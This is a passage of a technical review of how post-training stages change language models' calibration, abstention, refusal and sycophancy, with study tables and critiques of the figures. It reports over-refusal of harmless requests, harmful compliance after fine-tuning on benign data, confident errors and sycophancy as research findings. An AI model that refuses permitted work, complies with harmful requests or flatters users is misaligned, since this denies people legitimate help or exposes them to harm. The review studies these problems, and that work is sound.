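Comparing base and released models doesn't show which training stage changed their calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested every stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. For example, if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, their product is 0.873 and their geometric mean, the cube root of that product, is 0.956. The answer therefore counts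 as confident, even though the model gave it a probability of only 87 percent.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident errors | Wrong among confident answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5 | 0.3 | 63 | 4 |
| SFT | 13.3 | 1.2 | 258 | 8 |
| DPO | 21.3 | 2.8 | 621 | 12 |
| RLVR | 24.6 | 3.8 | 852 | 13 |

Huang and colleagues report that confident errors rose 13.7-fold, a figure they calculated from rounded percentages (the counts give 13.5). Confident errors rose because the final model gave about 4.2 times as many confident answers as the base model, and its confident answers were wrong about 3.2 times as often. Most of the additional confident answers were correct.

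Sharper probabilities could produce both changes without any new mistakes. Suppose the base model gives some answers a probability of 0.8 and gets 80 percent of them right. If training raises their probabilities above 0.95 without changing the answers, they join the confident group and raise its error rate. The measurements fit this explanation, since the model's probabilities for the first token became more concentrated at each stage. But they don't rule out new mistakes, and the paper's tables disagree about whether accuracy fell. One table shows it falling from 55 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 46 percent for Meta's own assistant version, while another shows it rising between the same two models on both sets of questions.

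SFT caused the largest proportional increase in confident errors, multiplying them by about four, but DPO added the most, 363. RLVR added 231 more, although its training data contained no trivia and it had hardly changed Tülu 3's sycophancy scores. The increase at SFT goes against what Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, possibly because the student copied its teachers' certainty.

The paper's other main finding, that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five pairs of models, is less certain. The base models make so few confident errors that small differences in the count change the ratio a great deal. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, different tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to the weights and less to the chat format, but their figures don't really support this. The Llama 3 8B base model made 18 confident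 errors, while the post-trained model made 637 in its chat format and 108 when given plain text. Removing the chat format therefore eliminated about 85 percent of the increase, compared with about two thirds for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral 7B.

Answer length can also distort the measure. In a second lineage, built on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT checkpoint had started answering in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT checkpoint made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

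### When DPO raises or lowers overconfidence

The amount of DPO training also matters. Huang and colleagues gave a Mistral 7B assistant further DPO training on ordinary preference data. One pass through the data raised its confident errors only slightly, from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6 to 43.8 percent. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so training keeps sharpening the model's predictions. When they capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy. The cap removed only part of the problem, since the model's ECE still rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.36 after the tenth.

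DPO can also improve calibration when the responses in each preference pair differ only in their confidence scores. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to break its answers into separate claims and give each a confidence score. Another model then rewrote only the scores to match an external check of the claims. DPO used the rewritten version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. On biographies, the DPO stage reduced ECE from 0.44 to 0.20.

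The improvement mostly restores calibration the model had lost, since its ECE on biographies was 0.12 before any of this training. On a broader set of factual questions, DPO left ECE at about 0.16 but improved AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65.

### What RLVR does to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of RLVR by training Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They report that calibration error on AIME24, a set of 2024 competition problems, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while accuracy improved.

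These numbers measure "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The paper's detailed results list them as averages over five test sets and give 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME24. Ordinary ECE fell instead, from 0.461 to 0.370 on AIME24 and from 0.311 to 0.248 on average. Positive calibration error omits some of ECE's terms, so it can't be larger than ECE for the same answers, yet in several rows it is. The calculation must differ from the published formula, and the reported rise is weak evidence that calibration got worse.

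AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Ma and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but does not make the set more representative of mathematics in general.

In their broader and more informative results, average accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, while the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The model got more problems right, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. In the same kind of experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, RLVR lowered ECE in nine of ten comparisons. Whether RLVR damages calibration therefore depends on whether calibration is measured by ranking (AUROC) or by average error (ECE).

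ECE can fall even as a model's stated confidence becomes less useful. A model that always states 100 percent confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so training that makes it more accurate also lowers its ECE. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The final ECE matched the error rate of 37.0 percent, and the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model must have been stating nearly the same very high confidence for almost every answer.

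ECE is also close to the error rate in other experiments. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. After ordinary RLVR, the smaller model had an error rate of 21.1 percent and an ECE of 0.211 on similar problems, while the larger one had an error rate of 16.7 percent and an ECE of 0.162. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model had an error rate of 40.1 percent and an ECE of 0.400. The two measures differ more in other results. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the smaller model had an error rate of 95 percent and an ECE of 0.79. In Ma and colleagues' run, the average error rate was 43 percent and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.37.

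If a recipe uses RLVR that rewards only correct answers, the ECE of the model's stated confidence will probably be close to the model's error rate or somewhat below it. A forecaster can make this starting estimate from the model's accuracy, which technical reports usually provide.

It also explains why the damage to calibration is easier to see outside the training subject, where accuracy improves less. On six other sets of questions, Damani and colleagues' model was about as accurate after RLVR as before, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Both models that Finlay and colleagues trained had a higher ECE after RLVR on all three unfamiliar tests.

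Token probabilities can still indicate which answers are likely to be correct when the model's stated confidence does not. In Damani and colleagues' RLVR model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, against 0.50 for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.75 against 0.53. A developer with access to token probabilities could use them to pick out doubtful answers, but a user who asks the model how sure it is would learn almost nothing.

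Yoon and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Damani and colleagues cite that work to suggest that reasoning about uncertainty helps a model state it. The two results are compatible if reasoning allows a model to recognize its uncertainty and the reward determines whether it learns to report it. Models with and without reasoning training can also differ in much more than the RLVR stage, so comparing them does not isolate that stage's effect.

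### Rewards that score confidence

Changing the reward affects stated confidence much more than any other choice in these experiments. Damani and colleagues used a reward called RLCR, which is correctness minus the Brier score. Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and confidence parts of the response separately. In their method, CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues ask the model for one confidence before the reasoning and another after the answer.

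The table shows accuracy in percent, followed by the ECE of stated confidence, on questions similar to the training data.

| Training | HotpotQA, 7B (Damani and colleagues) | Five mathematics sets, 8B (Ma and colleagues) | Mathematics, 7B (Finlay and colleagues) | Mathematics, 30B (Finlay and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.7 / 0.53 | 46.4 / 0.44 | 76.1 / 0.21 | 75.1 / 0.14 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 / 0.37 | 57.4 / 0.37 | 78.9 / 0.21 | 83.3 / 0.16 |
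| RLCR | 62.1 / 0.03 | 56.5 / 0.14 | 78.6 / 0.09 | 82.6 / 0.03 |
| DCPO (simplified in the last two columns) | – | 60.8 / 0.13 | 78.9 / 0.06 | 81.7 / 0.03 |
| CALIBER | – | – | 78.0 / 0.03 | 81.7 / 0.02 |

Scoring confidence cut ECE by more than half in all four columns, compared with rewarding correctness alone. Finlay and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report the in-domain figures, so those figures look slightly better than they should.

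Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes a model less accurate. They prove that a small step towards higher accuracy tends to worsen calibration when a model is overconfident and has higher confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones. This does not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof that one reward can serve both goals, because that proof concerns the end point of training. In most measurements, RLCR lowers accuracy only slightly. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, its average accuracy was 56.5 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for ordinary RLVR when that model also had to state its confidence. They emphasize a larger drop on AIME24, from 40.0 to 32.8 percent, which amounts to about two problems. The main exception is the 30-billion-parameter model on GPQA, where accuracy was 60 percent after ordinary RLVR and 43 percent after RLCR.

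DCPO compares each stated confidence with a target halfway between that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of all eight answers sampled for the problem. If six of the eight are correct, a correct answer has a target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and a wrong one has a target of 0.375. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy. But the penalty is the absolute distance from the target, so it doesn't always reward honesty. In this example, a model that can't tell which of its answers are right would do best by always stating 87.5 percent, although its chance of success is 75 percent.

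CALIBER uses squared penalties and gives each of the model's two confidence estimates its own target. The first estimate comes before the reasoning, when only the problem's apparent difficulty is available, so its target is the group's success rate. The target for the second is whether the finished answer is correct. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well on familiar mathematics but worse elsewhere. For example, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.13 with the targets swapped and 0.08 with CALIBER.

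These improvements carry over to new subjects, though not completely. On Damani and colleagues' six other question sets, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary RLVR. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced ECE from 0.61 to 0.09 in the smaller model and from 0.40 to 0.03 in the larger one. But on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, both CALIBER models answered only about 5 percent of questions correctly, and their ECEs were 0.30 and 0.40. A developer who trained and tested only on mathematics would have greatly overestimated how well calibrated the models would be on such questions.

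### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can be overconfident in its answers and still recognize unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize such questions, using more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight, points out that it is missing or says "I don't know." The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, as judged by a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

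Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even on mathematics and science questions. This often cited figure comes from only two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out. The reasoning models in those pairs were s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy and lowered abstention further.

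*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary assistant versions and found that the reasoning models tended to abstain less when they should. Their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so the problem was not simply that they reasoned too briefly before answering.

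*The Missing "I Don't Know"* attributes models' reluctance to abstain to reinforcement learning that gives no credit for abstaining. This follows from the incentives under right-or-wrong grading, but such training can't be the direct cause in the two AbstentionBench pairs. Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, with no reward for correct answers. They may have picked up the reluctance from that model, which had been through reinforcement learning. A recipe that lists only SFT on reasoning traces could therefore produce much the same problem.

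Tülu 3 provides a closer test because Kirichenko and colleagues also measured its stages. Post-training improved abstention overall compared with the base model, except on questions whose context lacked necessary details. RLVR reversed part of the gain. SFT and DPO together therefore made Tülu 3 abstain more on unanswerable questions, even though they multiplied its confident errors on trivia by ten. These results can both be true because SFT examples can teach the model to recognize the flaw in an unanswerable question, whereas a trivia question has an answer that the model may not know.

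An obvious remedy is to add unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning data. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this and requires the model to answer such questions by first declining, then saying what information is missing or asking for it. Its initial SFT data contain roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so that the model does not learn to favor one kind of response.

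Such training might make a model give up on hard but solvable problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) checked this on 450 difficult mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises. The share that Qwen3 solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4 to 86.9 percent, a difference of two problems. For a DeepSeek model, it rose from 76.7 to 77.8 percent. The gains are too small to mean much, and there is no sign of harm. However, a model could wrongly decline to answer in some attempts and still solve the problem in another, so the test could miss a modest increase in giving up.

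### Which recipe detail predicts best

The grading rule is the best predictor of stated confidence. When Finlay and colleagues changed what the reward measured but kept the starting checkpoint, data and basic algorithm fixed, the smaller model's ECE on familiar mathematics ranged from 0.21 to 0.03. RLCR also beat correctness-only training on every unfamiliar test in their study and in the study by Damani and colleagues. The evidence covers models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and mostly questions with short, checkable answers, so the same rule is less certain to work for much larger models or long responses. Liu and Wang found that a single joint reward led to overconfidence when each response contained many claims.

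The training stage is a better guide to token probabilities than to abstention. ECE rose after post-training in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, and confident errors rose at each of Tülu 3's three stages. A forecaster can expect almost any ordinary post-training to sharpen token probabilities but has little basis for predicting by how much. SFT on instructions and SFT on reasoning traces seem to have opposite effects on abstention.

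The algorithm is the least useful part of a training recipe for predicting calibration. GRPO produced both the models that claimed near certainty about everything and some of the best-calibrated ones, and DPO worsened or improved calibration depending on the preference pairs. The most useful detail is how training scores a confident wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", which a recipe that specifies only "GRPO on mathematics" leaves out.

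## Experiments on refusal after changes to data and reasoning training

Developers include safety examples in the SFT data to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other subjects can undo the effect. The amount of safety data therefore does not by itself determine how a model treats such requests. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, reported that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content could make them comply with more harmful requests.

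### Harmless data that weakens refusal

Newer results differ on the size of this effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the test on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using an ordinary instruction dataset called Dolly. After training, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a substantial increase. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no change after training on Alpaca, a similar dataset. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The Dolly experiment used a higher learning rate and adjusted more weights, so the difference could be due to the intensity of the training as well as to the data.

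Wang and colleagues propose that training on harmless data weakens refusal when the data answers requests the model would otherwise have refused. They altered harmless requests so that the model often declined them, then trained it to respond with the original, harmless answers. Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score rose to 2.82, and two smaller models reached 2.56 and 2.08. A content filter flagged none of the training examples. As with sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data, inspecting the examples would not have revealed the risk.

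A developer can get a better warning by checking how often the original model refuses the training requests. Wang and colleagues built four datasets from the same 100 examples, with identical answers. The original model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the requests in them, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. But in another experiment with nine datasets, the refusal rate hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.10). The model initially refused 91 percent of the requests in one dataset and 94 percent in another, but it failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests after training on the first and only 5 percent after training on the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the change stays local if some superficial feature lets the model recognize the training requests. They have no way to measure this in advance for an arbitrary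 dataset.

Most ordinary datasets probably carry less risk. The model initially refused 2 percent of the requests in one existing harmless dataset and 8 percent in another. When Wang and colleagues mixed their altered examples with ordinary ones, most of the damage appeared only once the altered examples made up more than 70 percent of the data.

If the damage comes from learning to answer instead of refusing, training on the same altered requests with refusals as the responses should do no damage. Wang and colleagues tried this with a single refusal sentence. The trained model refused every harmful request, but it also refused all 200 ordinary requests in a separate test. A model trained on 154 different refusals still refused 66.5 percent of the ordinary requests, compared with 3 percent before training. Both models refused too indiscriminately for either attempt to confirm the explanation.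 The refusals were also much less varied than the 1,000 answers in the main experiment, and Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with equally varied refusals.

### Reasoning data and refusal

Training on reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistant models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning written by another model. They counted how many of 300 harmful requests each model complied with, judging only the final answer. They also ran checks with other models and data.

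| Model and training data | Harmful requests fulfilled, before → after (%) | Accuracy on GPQA science questions, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, reasoning traces | 10.0 → 20.3 | 30 → 29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning traces | 13.3 → 25.3 | 33 → 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning traces, first run | 7.0 → 6.3 | 38 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning traces, second run | 7.0 → 4.7 | 38 → 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B, reasoning traces | 12.7 → 5.0 | 29 → 29 |
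| Ministral 3 3B, reasoning traces | 34.0 → 30.7 | 42 → 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0 → 12.7 | 30 → 25 |

Harmful compliance roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models but fell slightly in the 14-billion-parameter one. It also fell in the Gemma and Ministral models, though these were trained on more than twice as many examples. Ministral also lost so much ability that it may simply have become worse at fulfilling requests.

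MetaMathQA, the control corpus, contains step-by-step mathematics solutions without marked thinking sections. Training on it raised harmful compliance by only eight requests out of 300, which could be noise, while training on the reasoning traces raised it by 31. This suggests that the choice of reasoning data matters, but it does not show which feature is responsible, because the two corpora differ in subject matter, length and source as well as in the thinking sections. Zhu and colleagues count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if the model's reasoning ability holds up. They excluded MetaMathQA because the model's reasoning scores fell, so its exclusion is not evidence that the corpus is safe.

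The two affected models still seemed to recognize harmful requests after training, since a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98 percent accuracy from their internal activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found something similar in poorly aligned reasoning models. Internal signs of refusal stayed strong for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The classifier used to measure these signs was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse.

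Larger models do not necessarily keep refusing harmful requests after reasoning training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested s1.1 7B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on reasoning traces. It responded safely to 38 percent of harmful requests, averaged over three tests, compared with 83 percent for the original model. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 responded safely to 28 percent. Zhu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model may have kept refusing partly because they trained only a small set of added weights.

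RLVR seems to harm safety less than SFT on reasoning traces. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that RLVR on mathematics or code maintained or improved Qwen2.5 models' safety on five sets of harmful prompts, while SFT on reasoning traces reduced it. Their theory uses the covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy, with safety in place of agreement. If every response to a harmful request gets zero reward, the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change in safety. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't guarantee that mathematics training is safe. Training on one kind of prompt can change a model's behavior on another, as when Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on unrelated preference pairs.

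### Refusal at each stage of Olmo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B's final answers gave substantive help with harmful requests. It used two test sets, and a Claude model judged the answers.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
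| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate on both routes, and after the final RLVR stage both models still had higher unsafe rates than the Instruct SFT checkpoint. A forecast from the SFT checkpoint would have been roughly right on SORRY-Bench but would have missed a doubling of Instruct's unsafe rate on AILuminate. The Think route ended with more unsafe answers than Instruct, but the routes use different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

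Reasoning before answering can itself make a model's responses less safe. Latif and colleagues switched the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe responses by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase was not statistically clear for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

Three versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but their rates of unsafe answers differed widely with the training task. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. Training on mathematics changed that rate little, to 35.1 percent, and on AILuminate the mathematics version was slightly worse than the base model. Training on instruction following lowered the SORRY-Bench rate to 10.3 percent, while training on general chat raised it to 55.7 percent. If the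 chat grader gave high scores to helpful answers whatever the request, that would explain the increase, but Latif and colleagues did not test this.

These figures cover only harmful requests, and the safety average in the Olmo 3 report does not show how often models refuse harmless ones. Ettinger and colleagues averaged ten tests, of which only XSTest and WildJailbreak check for over-refusal. Another, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a training stage that reduced the model's knowledge would raise its safety score.

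### Safety material in reasoning training, and its cost

Reasoning training can also strengthen refusal if it includes safety material. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI taught models the text of safety policies and trained them to reason about the policies before answering. They reported better resistance to harmful requests and less over-refusal. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trains a model to check whether a response violates a policy, then continues with reinforcement learning. *AlphaAlign* (2025) applies RLVR to refusal. A program checks whether the model refused and compares this with a label marking the request as harmful or harmless. This reward discourages over-refusal as well as harmful compliance, because a model that always refuses is right only half the time if half the training requests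 are harmful.

Adding safety data afterwards can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 7B on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, most of them written by other models. They then had s1.1 rephrase the reasoning and answers in its own words and repeated the training with this version.

| Safety dataset | Safe responses (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Safe responses, rephrased data (%) | Reasoning accuracy, rephrased data (%) |
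|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 57.8 | – | – |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 18.5 | 96.3 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 | 40.7 | 98.1 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 42.3 |

Training on the original datasets lowered reasoning accuracy by 17 to 39 percentage points. Rephrasing the data recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and more than half for R1-ACT, but little for STAR-1. In the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy from 68.4 to 47.0 percent, while the rephrased version lowered it only to 60.1 percent. Xie and colleagues conclude that the loss comes largely from training on text unlike the model's own. In a separate test with 600 examples, raising the rephrased share from zero to 100 percent increased accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. Accuracy was 16.4 percent in another experiment under what seems to be the same starting condition, so the exact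 size of the recovery is uncertain.

Part of the tax may be over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models kept repeating safety phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems changed so much. A model that refuses a mathematics problem as unsafe will score badly even if it can still solve it.

Safety training can also avoid reducing reasoning accuracy in at least one case. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the rephrased DirectRefusal data, the model responded safely 98.7 percent of the time and its reasoning accuracy was 59.2 percent, slightly higher than before the training. Training the added weights on the original data instead left the rate of safe responses unchanged at 38.3 percent.

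### The order of training

The order of two training stages can matter as much as their content. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three assistant models on two datasets, one that teaches them to decline questions they cannot answer and one that teaches them to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

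| Model and order of training | MMLU accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 62.9 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 69.4 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 95.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 69.0 | 12.3 | 35.3 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 64.4 | 18.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 94.8 | 65.8 |
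| Gemma 2 9B, original | 71.2 | 57.1 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.6 | 72.7 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 60.3 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

Safety training followed by knowledge training lowered MMLU accuracy by 8 to 16 points, while the reverse order kept it within 2 points of the original. The safety-first models refused more harmful requests but also refused most of the harmless ones. A forecaster who looked only at harmful requests would have picked the worse order. Mixing the two datasets into a single stage gave Llama refusal rates similar to those of the knowledge-first order, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 55.4 percent.

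Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses responses in general before knowledge training can make refusal more selective. Their figures don't fit this well, because Llama refused only 12.4 percent of the harmless requests after safety training alone, but 74.8 percent when knowledge training followed. Knowledge training by itself also raised the rate, to 59.6 percent. A simpler explanation is that a model that learns to say "I can't answer that" also starts refusing requests that merely look harmful, and that safety training corrects the problem only if it comes last. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety do overlap inside the models, where the activation directions for the two had cosine similarities of about 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions).

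Llama 3 8B refused only 21 percent of AdvBench requests in this study, whereas Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, refused about 99 percent. The studies used different methods to detect refusals, and the gap is too large to compare their figures directly. The contrast between the two orders is more reliable than the absolute refusal rates because it appeared in all three models under the same measurement.

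### How the training responses are worded

Safety examples usually begin with a stock refusal and then explain the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested these parts separately. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the wording of the safety responses.

When the training responses contained both a refusal and a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. It answered 71 percent when they contained only the reason, and 80 percent when the reason named the specific danger in the request. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 49, 75 and 83 percent. Compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly. On the test with the largest increase, Mistral's compliance rate went from 0 percent with the full responses to 6 percent with reasons alone and 8 percent with specific reasons. General ability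 hardly changed.

Repetition seems to be part of the problem. Starting every reason-only response with "Thank you for asking!" lowered Llama's rate of answering harmless XSTest requests from 71 to 44 percent, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different ones raised the rate from 39 to 55 percent, still below the 71 percent for reasons alone. Kim and Kim also tried adding the stock refusal only to training responses about requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88 percent when no training responses had the refusal. The model had apparently learned to associate the word with refusing, regardless of what the request meant.

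All four models were trained from base checkpoints in one short stage. Nobody has shown that the same wording would reduce over-refusal in a full recipe, where preference optimization and RLVR follow.

### Forecasting harmful compliance and over-refusal

Whether the last stages of a recipe include safety examples predicts well how a model will respond to plainly harmful requests. Training on just ten examples from any of Xie and colleagues' three datasets raised s1.1 7B's rate of safe responses from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent. Safety examples predict responses to other kinds of harmful request less reliably. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, the model responded safely 98.4 percent of the time on the three main tests but still produced harmful content in 40 percent of cases on a fourth.

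The same information does little to predict over-refusal. Three of the models that Xie and colleagues trained had almost identical safety scores, between 98.2 and 98.4 percent, but they answered 30, 49 and 81 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. The model that answered 81 percent was trained on the full R1-ACT dataset, which teaches a model to assess whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer. Training instead on a ten-example subset containing only harmful requests reduced that share to 44 percent. Forecasting over-refusal requires knowing whether the safety data includes harmless requests with proper answers, how the refusals are worded, and whether later training also teaches the model to decline questions.

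Even then, correcting over-refusal can affect how a model handles harmful requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects harmless requests that resemble attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and trains the model on answers to them. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused such requests 17.5 percent of the time. If the refusals had been spread evenly, only about one request in a thousand would have drawn four refusals in four attempts, but about 9 percent did, so the model was consistently refusing particular requests. Training it to answer requests it tends to refuse is similar to the training that Wang and colleagues found could weaken refusal of harmful ones. Safety data therefore needs examples of both harmless and harmful requests, but no experiment has yet established what balance would let a developer forecast both error rates.

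## Comparisons of released models by size and reasoning

Most developers keep their checkpoints and training data private, so a reviewer of a closed model may know only who made it, when it came out, roughly how large it is and whether it reasons before answering. Researchers have compared released models to find out how well these facts predict sycophancy.

### Does sycophancy grow with size?

The claim that larger models are more sycophantic goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On opinion questions, the larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer. Recent papers such as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still cite this result. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with users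 rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Because the PaLM models share a developer and much of their training recipe, this comparison isolates size better than one between unrelated models.

The trend may partly reflect differences in comprehension. In the opinion test, a model has to infer the user's preferred answer from a short biography. A model too small to do this will score about 50 percent even if it tends to agree with users whenever it knows their view. Wei and colleagues mention this possible explanation but do not test it.

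On the questions about language research, agreement with the user did not rise with size in OpenAI's base models. The 175-billion-parameter davinci gave the user's preferred answer an average probability of about 54 percent, close to chance. Using a prompt closer to Anthropic's raised the figure only to 57 percent. Counting how often the preferred answer was the more likely one, as Perez and colleagues had done, also made little difference. The prompt and the scoring rule therefore do not explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models differ, and their pretraining data may be the reason. OpenAI's fine-tuned models varied more. Text-davinci-002 agreed with users much more than text-davinci-001, although both had 175 billion parameters.

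Results for newer assistant models also conflict. Among the ten models that Blank and colleagues compared, larger ones often gave in more, but there were clear exceptions among the teacher models in their experiment. The larger OLMo 2 model gave in less often than the smaller one. Model family could also matter more than size, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave in more often than a Qwen3 model about 30 times its size.

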